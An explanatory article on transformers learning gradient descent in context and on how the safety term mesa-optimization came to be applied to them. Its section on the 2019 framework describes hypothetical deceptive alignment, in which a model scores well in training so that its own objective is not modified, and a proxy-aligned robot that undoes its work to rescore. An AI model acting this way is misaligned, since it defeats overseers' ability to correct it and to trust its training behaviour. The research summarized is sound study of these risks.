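# In-context learning as learned optimization, and what it shows about mesa-optimization

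## What are in-context learning and mesa-optimization, and how did they come to be discussed together?

In-context learning occurs when a trained neural network gets better at a task because its input contains examples or other data about that task, with no change to the network's weights. Anyone can observe it by typing a few worked examples into a chatbot. Mesa-optimization is a term from AI safety research for when training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process, with an objective of its own. It began in 2019 as a hypothesis about future systems. Since 2022, several groups of machine-learning researchers have connected the two. They report that small networks trained on artificial tasks can learn to run a learning algorithm, often something close to gradient descent, on the data in their input, and some of them call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Researchers disagree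 about whether these networks are what the safety researchers meant by the term.

### Transformers and learning from the input

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the network design behind large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in two steps.

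The first step, attention, moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and a function called the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and uses the sum to update the current token's vector. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Much of the theory discussed later concerns a simplified layer, linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and weights the values by the inner products of keys and queries.

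A network's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its queries, keys, values and so on. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. The training program measures the error of the network's predictions (the loss), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights are fixed. Only the vectors then differ from one input to the next, so anything the network learns from its input must be stored in them.

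*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed how much a model can do under that restriction. In one illustration, the prompt opens with the instruction "Translate English to French", continues with a few English words, each followed by an arrow and its French equivalent, and ends with "cheese =>". The model predicts the next token, as it always does, and a good prediction here begins the word "fromage". Brown, Mann and colleagues call this few-shot learning, and typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. The examples help, sometimes by a fair amount. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt.

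Researchers who want to know how in-context learning works tend to use lists of numbers rather than translation, because nobody can say exactly what GPT-3 already knew about French. For example, the input might be (1, 3), (2, 6), (5, 15), followed by a 4 whose partner is missing. The missing number is 12, since each *y* is three times its *x*. In the experiments *x* is usually a vector and the rule is *y* = *w*·*x*, where *w* is a hidden vector that the experimenters draw afresh for every list. A network therefore can't do well by storing one *w* in its weights, and has to extract *w*, or something that does the same job, from the pairs in the input. A statistician with the same list would choose the *w* that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, (*w*·*x* − *y*)², over all the pairs, and one way to find it is gradient descent on *w*. This led researchers to suspect that a transformer might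 be doing something similar inside a single forward pass.

It was unclear from the start how much language models actually learn during in-context learning. Brown and colleagues described their setup as meta-learning, which means training a model across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. They called training, which changes the weights, the outer loop, and in-context learning, which runs within the forward pass, the inner loop. But they added in a footnote that these terms were meant to be agnostic about whether the model learns a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or only recognises a pattern it met in training. Usage has since shifted, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often reserve "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to be learning a new task.

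Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a broader measure of in-context learning that doesn't require tasks. They counted any fall in the loss as the text goes on. Their score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means that the model gets more out of what it has already read. This measure includes every use of context, but it doesn't show which behaviour is responsible.

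### The 2019 framework

The terminology of mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer.

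Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something that was optimized but is not an optimizer. A person searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues put most image classifiers in the same category, because training optimizes them for low error and they then apply what they learned. By contrast, a program that predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted result is an optimizer. Training could in principle produce a neural network that works this way.

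When this happens, there are two optimizers. The training process, usually gradient descent on the weights, is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among models is the base objective. The trained network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" was coined to pair with "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The term "mesa-optimizer" applies to the network as a whole, insofar as the network implements an optimization process, rather than to a separate agent inside it.

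Programmers write down the base objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues put this in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and π is its policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. On the left, training picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. On the right, the network arrives at a policy by maximizing its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear on the left. Training acts on it only through the behaviour it leads to, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

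This gap creates what they call the inner alignment problem, the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the more familiar problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want. Even if a team's training signal captured exactly what they wanted, the network could still end up optimizing for something else. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across the situations it may meet, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not reliably beyond it.

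Suppose, for example, that an agent is trained in mazes where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and that every door happens to be red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If the trained agent is moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the doors, in which case it was robustly aligned. It may instead navigate just as skilfully to the red objects, or, as Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote, fail to navigate competently at all. Going to the red objects is the troubling outcome, because the agent is still competent but pursues an objective other than the intended one. Ordinary failures to generalize are less worrying in this respect, since an incompetent system rarely gets far in the wrong direction.

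In the maze, the mismatch depends on a coincidence in the training data. It can also come from a causal link, which Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. But if it had a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it would do so in order to sweep again. They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced brains that pursue food, company and many other things, and some people decide not to have children. They offer this as an evocative analogy and say in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

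They consider deceptive alignment one of the most dangerous possibilities. In this scenario, a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from the base objective models the base objective and scores well on it in training, because a poor score would lead training to change the mesa-optimizer's own objective. They argue that this requires the mesa-optimizer to have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, to have some model of the base objective and of being selected to score well on it, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

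The paper is much more guarded than its later reputation might suggest. In it, Hubinger and colleagues call their work "still only speculative" and state that the machine-learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They gave theoretical considerations instead of demonstrations because they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that inducing it in an existing one would probably take an artificial setup designed for the purpose. They also admitted that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which, together with the difficulty of reading an algorithm off a network's weights, would make it hard to tell whether any given model was one. Their worry rests on the assumption that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, but they were unsure of this and noted that search might turn out to be neither necessary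 nor sufficient for one.

They judged meta-learning to be the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. They had in mind two lines of work in reinforcement learning (training by reward), by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues. In both, a network trained across many varied environments appeared to have acquired a learning procedure that it ran without further changes to its weights. This fitted their argument that diverse tasks favour learned optimization.

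### How the term reached in-context learning research

In 2020, Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that in-context learning "would be an obvious future mechanism" for the kind of hidden optimization hypothesized in the 2019 paper, whether or not it already was one. They reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers, and their account of in-context learning focused on induction heads, which are attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

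In December 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues released *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. They showed that one layer of linear self-attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the pairs in its input, compared small trained transformers with that construction, and described the trained networks as mesa-optimizers. Readers concerned with AI safety discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, under a link post titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One commenter, davidad, called the result strong empirical evidence "that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, thought that calling such a network an optimizer was vacuous.

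A follow-up from von Oswald's group, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), moved the term into its title and explained why. The group hypothesised that training a transformer to predict the next token installs a gradient-based optimization algorithm in its forward pass. Following Hubinger and colleagues, they called this learned process mesa-optimization, to distinguish it from the base optimization that the experimenters control. On their account, the process minimizes an in-context objective, which is a loss computed over the part of the sequence that the model has processed so far. They emphasised that the algorithm arose as a by-product of training and was not built into the architecture.

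In this sense the word has become a fairly ordinary technical term. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, use "mesa-optimizer" for a transformer whose forward pass is equivalent to optimizing an inner objective function in context, which in the case they analyse is a least-squares error. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality (the way complex meanings are built from simpler parts), cites Hubinger and colleagues and uses "mesa-optimization" as a neutral label for the inner-loop algorithm. It stresses that the inner algorithm can differ from the outer one, but the differences it lists are in how the network learns, such as the learning rate, the updating procedure and the inductive biases. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of how transformers classify in context, still cites the 2019 paper.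 Gradient descent remains one of several interpretations of in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists it alongside Bayesian inference, linear regression and meta-learning.

Hubinger and colleagues treated the mesa-objective as unknown, and most of their 2019 paper is about how it might go wrong. In the later in-context learning papers, the objective is a prediction error on the data in the input, which looks harmless and is close to the loss that the experimenters were already minimizing. The 2019 paper separated the question of under what circumstances learned models will be optimizers from the question of what their objective will be and how anyone can align it. Experiments on lists of (*x*, *y*) pairs address the first question most directly, and even a firm answer to it would leave open what a learned optimizer will optimize for.

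## How can a transformer carry out gradient descent in a single forward pass?

Since a transformer's weights stay fixed during a forward pass, any gradient descent it runs during that pass must train a second, much smaller model, which exists only in the vectors moving through the layers. For the lists of number pairs described above, the smaller model is the rule *y* = *Wx*, and gradient descent should move *W* from some starting value towards the hidden one.

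Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues wrote down weights that make one layer of linear self-attention take a single step of gradient descent (*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, December 2022, published 2023).

### One step in one layer

Suppose the input contains *N* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). The loss to reduce is the average squared error of the small model on those pairs, with a factor of one half to tidy up the derivative:

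$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W x_i - y_i\|^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes *W* by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

so each example contributes its error multiplied by its input.

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, so the correct output for 3 is 6. When *W* = 0, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which sum to −10. With a step size of 0.2 and two pairs, *W* changes by −0.2/2 × −10 = +1. The new *W* is 1, so the prediction for 3 moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer.

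The transformer has nowhere obvious to store the new *W*, so the construction keeps *W* where it was and changes the data instead. After the step, the error on example *i* is

$$(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

Adding Δ*W* to the model's weights gives the same loss as subtracting Δ*W* *x*ᵢ from each target. In the example, the pairs become (1, 1) and (2, 2), where each new target is the old target minus the prediction made with *W* = 1. A transformer can change the targets this way because each of its layers edits its vectors.

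The layer therefore has to compute Δ*W* *x*ⱼ for each token *j*. Writing *W*₀ for the starting value and substituting the formula for the gradient step gives

$$-\Delta W x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j)$$

This already has the form of linear self-attention. The key is *x*ᵢ, the query is *x*ⱼ, and the value is the error on example *i*. If each token is a vector with *x* on top and *y* underneath, the following matrices produce exactly this sum:

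$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

The key and query matrices copy *x* and discard *y*. The value matrix puts the error *W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ in the *y* slot and zeros in the *x* slot. The layer then multiplies the attention sum by the projection matrix *P*, which scales it by the step size, and adds the result to the token. Each token keeps its *x*, and its *y* becomes *y* − Δ*Wx*.

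The query token has an *x* but no *y*. Its *y* slot starts at −*W*₀*x*, the negative of the initial prediction. The same update changes this to −(*W*₀ + Δ*W*)*x*, and multiplying by −1 at the end gives the new prediction. In the example, the slot starts at 0, and the attention sum for *x* = 3 is as follows.

| Context pair | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
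| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products sum to −30. Multiplying by 0.2/2 gives −3, and flipping the sign gives 3, the same prediction as before.

The starting point *W*₀ and the step size η are part of the layer's weights, so they can be trained to work well on average across many lists. The weights also depend on the number of examples, through the 1/*N* in *P*, so the same weights take a larger step on a longer list. Different weights can produce the same output, because the output depends only on two products: *P* times the value matrix, and the transposed key matrix times the query matrix. Any comparison of a trained layer with the construction has to use those products.

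What the layer does can also be described without calling it optimization. When *W*₀ = 0, its prediction is a scaled sum of the known *y* values, each weighted by how similar its *x* is to the *x* whose *y* is being predicted. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer, but argue that the smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at one layer in isolation. This seems right, but it means that most of the case for calling the process optimization has to rest on what happens with several layers.

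### The older idea of fast weights

In the table, the layer multiplies each key by the query and then by the value. It could instead multiply the values by the keys first. That gives (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10, or −1 after scaling, and multiplying by the query, 3, gives −3 again. This order makes the weight change explicit, since −1 is −Δ*W*.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, applied this regrouping to linear self-attention in general:

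$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix that the layer builds from its input and then applies to the query. It acts as a weight matrix, but it changes with every token. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in the early 1990s. In his design, a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, continually updates the "fast weights" of a second network by adding products of pairs of vectors to them. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear transformers are formally equivalent to these systems, apart from normalisation.

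*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with an earlier version of the equivalence, from 2016. It also uses the algebra in the opposite direction, rewriting a linear layer trained by ordinary gradient descent as attention over its training examples. This shows how much each example contributes to a given prediction.

Fast weights alone don't amount to gradient descent. Adding the product of a value and a key stores an association between them, whether or not the matrix already returns the right value for that key. Old associations also interfere with new ones once there are more associations than the keys have dimensions. To address this, Schlag and colleagues changed the layer to look up the value that the matrix currently returns for a key and add only a fraction of the difference between that and the new value. This is the delta rule, an error-correcting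 update from 1960, and it is equivalent to a gradient step on one example.

Von Oswald's group kept the standard linear layer unchanged and put the error into the value vector, so the layer computes every error from the same *W*₀. As *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out, a linear transformer doesn't use its existing fast weights when it generates the next update, whereas the delta-rule version does. One standard layer therefore performs one step on all the examples together, and a second step needs a second layer.

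### Repeating the step

After the first layer, the tokens in the example are (1, 1), (2, 2) and, for the query, (3, −3). A second layer with the same weights computes the values −1 and −2. The attention sum for the query is (−1 × 3) + (−2 × 6) = −15, or −1.5 after scaling. The slot moves from −3 to −4.5, so the prediction is 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, because its second step takes *W* from 1 to 1.5. A third layer would give 5.25, and each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

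This only works if the layer takes its keys and values from the context pairs alone, not from the query token. The restriction makes no difference in the first layer when *W*₀ = 0, because the query's own value is then zero. In the second layer, the query's slot holds −3, so without the restriction (3, −3) would act as another training example.

With a single input dimension, a step size of 0.4 would have reached the answer in one step, making the extra layers unnecessary. With several dimensions, usually no single step size suits them all. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix *X*, the eigenvalues of *XX*ᵀ measure how widely the inputs are spread in different directions. Each step multiplies the remaining error in *W* along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/*N*. The step size must be small enough to keep the error from growing in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so the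 error shrinks slowly in directions with small eigenvalues.

Von Oswald and colleagues ran into this when their trained multi-layer networks did better than plain gradient descent. They could account for the difference with a variant that they named GD++. Alongside the usual step, each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j$$

This changes an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². For example, if γ is 0.05, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9. The ratio between them falls from 10 to less than 3, so the following layers can use a step size that suits both directions reasonably well. To do this, the construction needs only an identity block in the top left corner of the value matrix and a factor of −γ on the top half of *P*. The same attention sum then updates *x* and *y* together.

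The strength of this correction is limited because a direction whose eigenvalue is close to 1/γ shrinks to almost nothing, and the information in it is lost. The paper describes its explanation of why GD++ helps as heuristic.

### Approximating a matrix inverse

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* studies a setting closer to language modelling. The input is a sequence of vectors, each roughly a linear function of the one before, and the network has to predict the next vector at every position. Each vector and its successor form a training pair. The one-layer construction still works here, and the layer can take a gradient step for every position in parallel.

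Stacking such layers no longer works properly, however, because tokens attend only to what came before them. A token near the start computes its Δ*W* from very few pairs while a later one uses many, so the leftover targets that the second layer receives come from different small models. The paper describes the result as a biased algorithm that is probably slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

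Its Proposition 2 gives an alternative, which starts from the exact solution. Regularised least squares finds the *W* that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. If *Y* holds the targets and ρ is the strength of the penalty, its prediction for a query *x* is

$$\hat{y} = Y X^\top \,(X X^\top + \rho I)^{-1} x$$

From right to left, this expression transforms the query by the inverse matrix and then multiplies the result by *YX*ᵀ. This multiplication is a single gradient step from *W* = 0, with a suitable step size, which one attention layer can perform. In the example, with no penalty, *XX*ᵀ is 1 + 4 = 5 and *YX*ᵀ is 2 + 8 = 10. Dividing the query, 3, by 5 gives 0.6, and the gradient step then gives the right answer, 10 × 0.6 = 6.

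The difficulty is the division, as linear attention only multiplies and adds. The earlier layers handle it with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series. Writing *A* for *XX*ᵀ + ρ*I*, and choosing a small enough α,

$$A^{-1}x = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha A)^k x$$

Adding a term to the sum requires multiplying the current approximation by *A*. Most of this multiplication is an attention sum, with the context inputs as both keys and values and the current approximation as the query. With α = 0.1, the example produces 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525, approaching 0.6.

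Multiplied by 10, those approximations give predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25, the same as plain gradient descent. They match because the series, in its basic form, gives the same prediction for a query as the same number of gradient steps from zero. The gain comes from having each position refine its own query vector and leave the context inputs unchanged, so later layers never use leftovers from mismatched models. The layers can also use a faster version, Chebyshev iteration, which varies α from layer to layer and adds a term resembling momentum. The approximation error falls as the number of layers grows, and in the limit the final step gives the exact regularised solution.

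### Other constructions, and ordinary transformers

At the same time as the 2022 construction, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) developed a much longer one, described in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They started from a more standard transformer, with softmax and feed-forward networks, and put each *x* and *y* in a separate token. They showed that a single layer can perform any one of four basic operations: copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying, dividing, and taking weighted sums. They then wrote gradient descent as a program in these operations. Multiplication, the least obvious of the four, relies on the slight curve of the feed-forward network's activation function, which closely approximates a product for small inputs.

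One gradient step on one example takes nine operations in sequence. The program computes *w*·*x*, subtracts *y*, multiplies by *x*, and so on, then writes the updated *w* into the hidden vectors for use in the next example's step. In the running example, with an effective step size of 0.2 and no penalty, *w* would go from 0 to 0.4 after the first pair and to 1.68 after the second, giving a prediction of 5.04. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas von Oswald's layer processes any number of examples at once.

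Akyürek and colleagues gave a second program that solves regularised least squares directly. It stores the inverse matrix and updates it after each example with the Sherman–Morrison formula. For *d*-dimensional inputs, the program needs vectors whose size grows with *d*², compared with *d* for gradient descent.

The shorter construction relies on two simplifications, both of which can be relaxed to some extent. It assumes that *x* and *y* arrive in the same token, but von Oswald and colleagues also gave weights for an earlier layer that merges them, using the tokens' positions to match each *x* with its *y*. It also removes the softmax. For a small score *a*, *e*ᵃ is roughly 1 + *a*, so softmax attention gives roughly the required sum plus an unwanted extra term. A layer that runs two attention operations side by side can cancel this term by subtracting one from the other, though the result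 only approximates gradient descent. The restriction to linear rules is easier to remove. If a feed-forward network transforms the inputs first, the same attention layer carries out gradient descent on a linear model of the transformed inputs, which covers many curved relationships.

For classification, the gradient is again an error times an input, where the error is the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the true label. *Softmax ≥ Linear* uses this to give weights that let a linear layer perform one step of gradient descent. Further steps are harder because the trick of subtracting from the targets relies on the error changing in proportion to *W*, and class probabilities don't change in proportion to *W*.

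With a different loss, softmax gives exactly the weights needed for a normalised form of gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) uses examples labelled +1 or −1 and a loss that falls exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. The gradient is then a sum of the examples weighted by exponentials. Dividing it by the loss makes the weights add up to one, as a softmax does. Each layer of the paper's construction performs one such normalised step exactly, updating a weight vector stored in its own token. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, adding layers brings the vector's direction ever closer to that of the boundary with the widest margin.

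### What a construction proves

Each of these results shows that there are weights with which a transformer of a certain size runs a certain algorithm. This is useful to know because there was no guarantee that a network with fixed weights could do so efficiently. Earlier theorems had shown that transformers can approximate a very wide range of functions, but Akyürek and colleagues point out that those proofs generally need very high precision, very deep networks or an external memory. A real model can easily fit one linear layer per gradient step.

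But the existence of such weights doesn't show that training finds them. Akyürek and colleagues say their proofs concern what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, and von Oswald's group doubted whether training would arrive at anything like the nine-operation program. Gradient descent, GD++, the Neumann series and the Sherman–Morrison updates can all solve the same regression problem, so a trained network may use one of them, a mixture, or something that nobody has written down.

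Zhang and Cao prove that training reaches their weights, but under rather favourable conditions. They train a single layer to reproduce the output of one gradient descent step, and then apply the trained layer repeatedly. Since the training signal already contains the gradient step, the result is little evidence about a network trained only on the correct answers. For that case, the main contribution of the one-layer construction is to predict which blocks of the two matrix products should be zero and which should be multiples of the identity. Researchers can test this by training a layer on prediction error alone and inspecting those blocks.

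## Do transformers trained on simple tasks actually learn this algorithm?

A single layer of linear self-attention learns gradient descent when trained on linear regression. Its weights end up almost identical to those in the gradient descent construction, and several proofs explain why. It is less clear what deeper networks and networks with a softmax learn. They behave as if they solve a least-squares problem in stages, but plain gradient descent doesn't describe them accurately, and more than one other algorithm might.

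### Evidence from performance alone

Early experiments measured only how well trained networks predict. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on lists of (*x*, *y*) pairs, each list generated by a different function. According to *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024), these networks could learn linear functions, decision trees and two-layer neural networks in context, and sometimes did better than conventional methods. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that the networks they trained matched the performance of models fitted by gradient descent. They also examined how the learner a network resembles varies with its depth and width.

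Results like these can't show which algorithm a network uses. Any sensible method gives 12 for the list (1, 3), (2, 6), (5, 15) and the query 4, so a network that answers 12 could be using any of them. Methods differ mostly in their mistakes, so one that makes many, such as a single step of gradient descent, is easier to recognise.

### One linear layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on lists of ten pairs. Each *x* had ten entries between −1 and 1, the hidden *w* came from a normal distribution, and each *y* was *w*·*x* with no noise. The layer then had to predict *y* for an eleventh *x*, and the loss counted only that prediction. Every training update used 2,048 newly generated lists, and the group repeated the training with five random seeds. They compared the trained layers with the constructed layer with *W*₀ = 0 and the step size that gave the lowest average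 error over 10,000 lists.

Ten noiseless pairs determine a ten-dimensional *w* exactly, so a perfect learner would make no errors. A short calculation shows that, for inputs like these, one gradient step with the best fixed step size still leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero.

The trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed one. To find out whether it also made the same individual errors, the group compared the two layers' predictions and sensitivities on 10,000 new lists. A sensitivity is the derivative of a prediction with respect to the query *x*. For a given list, each layer's prediction has the form *ŵ*·*x*, so the derivative is *ŵ*, the rule the layer has extracted from the list. The two layers' sensitivities pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and differed very little in size.

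Two networks can learn the same rule but compute it differently, so the group also compared the two matrix products that determine a linear layer's output. After correcting for differences in scale that cancel out between the two products, they found that the trained products visibly matched those in the construction. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a bad network, but this layer had the same loss as both originals.

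Tests on unfamiliar data also help distinguish gradient descent from other methods. A step size tuned for small inputs makes gradient descent overshoot on larger ones, whereas an exact least-squares method would have no trouble. The trained layer's error grew along with that of gradient descent. The two also matched when the inputs came from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions, none of which had appeared in training. The group then applied the same layer repeatedly. Both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged with full updates, but steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions when the group multiplied each update by 0.75.

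This is very good evidence about one layer, but it's less surprising than it looks. A linear layer can only add up values weighted by inner products, which leaves training few ways to use the examples. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove that one step of gradient descent is the optimal in-context learner for a single linear layer. The result therefore depends heavily on what the layer can compute, and is weak evidence that training favours gradient descent when a network has other options.

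### What training provably converges to

Even if gradient descent is the best that a layer can do, training might get stuck somewhere worse, because the loss is not convex in the layer's weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training a one-layer linear transformer on linear regression with normally distributed inputs leads to the global minimum of the loss. Ahn and colleagues (2023) also characterised that minimum in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*.

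At the minimum of the training loss, the layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before taking the step. The matrix adjusts the step size for each direction, since no single size suits them all. If the inputs are stretched in the same way in every list, training can store a suitable matrix in the weights. The best matrix is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. If they spread equally in all directions, the matrix acts as a single step size.

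Zheng and colleagues studied the harder case where the layer must predict the next vector of a sequence. Each vector is *W* times the one before, where *W* is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so each coordinate rotates from step to step and keeps its magnitude. They assumed that the layer's weights start in the right pattern, with multiples of the identity in two blocks and zeros elsewhere. They then proved that training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent from *W* = 0, provided that the distribution of the first vector meets a condition. It is enough for the vector's coordinates to be independent and share a well-behaved distribution with mean zero.

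A layer that learns this algorithm can still be bad at the task. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for a coordinate that started at *a* is the correct value multiplied by *ca*², where *c* is the learned step size. No single *c* makes this factor equal to 1 for every *a*. Training picks the *c* that minimizes the average of *a*²(1 − *ca*²)², which is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^6]}$$

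If the starting values are normally distributed with variance σ², then *c* = 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²), and the average of *ca*² is 1/5. So the layer runs the expected algorithm but, on average, predicts a fifth of the right value. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five-dimensional vectors and sequences of length 100. Longer sequences don't help, but the layer does succeed when every starting vector has a single non-zero entry of fixed size, because one step size then works for all of them.

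They also proved that training doesn't always produce plain gradient descent. When every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, the final weights can't have the required pattern unless the experimenters block changes to the off-diagonal entries. In their simulations, the two important blocks developed a strong diagonal with non-zero entries around it, which looks like some form of preconditioned gradient descent. The proof covers only that starting vector, though the paper presents the result as general.

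### Several linear layers

Plain gradient descent no longer fits the trained network once layers are stacked. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same linear layer twice, and it did better than two steps of gradient descent. Early in training, its sensitivities agreed well with those of gradient descent. As training continued, the sensitivities came to match those of GD++ instead, the variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. A trained network with five layers, each with its own weights, also did better than plain gradient descent and matched GD++, but only after the group tuned the step size and γ, the strength of the input transformation, separately for every layer.

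It's reasonable to be suspicious of the GD++ explanation. The gradient descent hypothesis clearly predicted how deeper networks would behave, and when that prediction failed, the researchers described a variant with extra adjustable parameters. GD++ was not a standard algorithm, and having ten such parameters in the five-layer comparison leaves a fair amount of room to fit the transformer's behavior. It may also seem odd that GD++ appears with two layers but not with one, if it is the better method.

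GD++ transforms the inputs that the next layer uses. A one-layer network has no next layer, so the transformation can't affect its prediction, and training doesn't favor it.

The worry about tuning also has a partial answer, because the data constrain what γ should be. The transformation almost erases any direction whose eigenvalue in *XX*ᵀ is close to 1/γ, so a useful γ should keep 1/γ above the largest eigenvalues that occur. Von Oswald and colleagues obtained γ from the weights of trained two-step networks for lists of different lengths.

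| Pairs in each list | Largest eigenvalue over 10,000 lists | γ in the trained network | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.179 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 7.7 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 0.056 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 0.029 | 34.5 |

The learned γ falls as the eigenvalues grow, and 1/γ exceeds the largest eigenvalue in each case. The learned values are close to the best values estimated from a rough analysis of convergence speed. For the network that repeats one layer, the weights are also evidence for GD++. They contain the extra diagonal block that GD++ requires, and averaging them with constructed weights did not raise the loss.

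The evidence is weaker for transformers with five separate layers. Averaging the weights raised the loss for most seeds, perhaps because one layer can undo the rescaling of another and the group's correction didn't account for that. Agreement with GD++ also worsened on data far from the training range.

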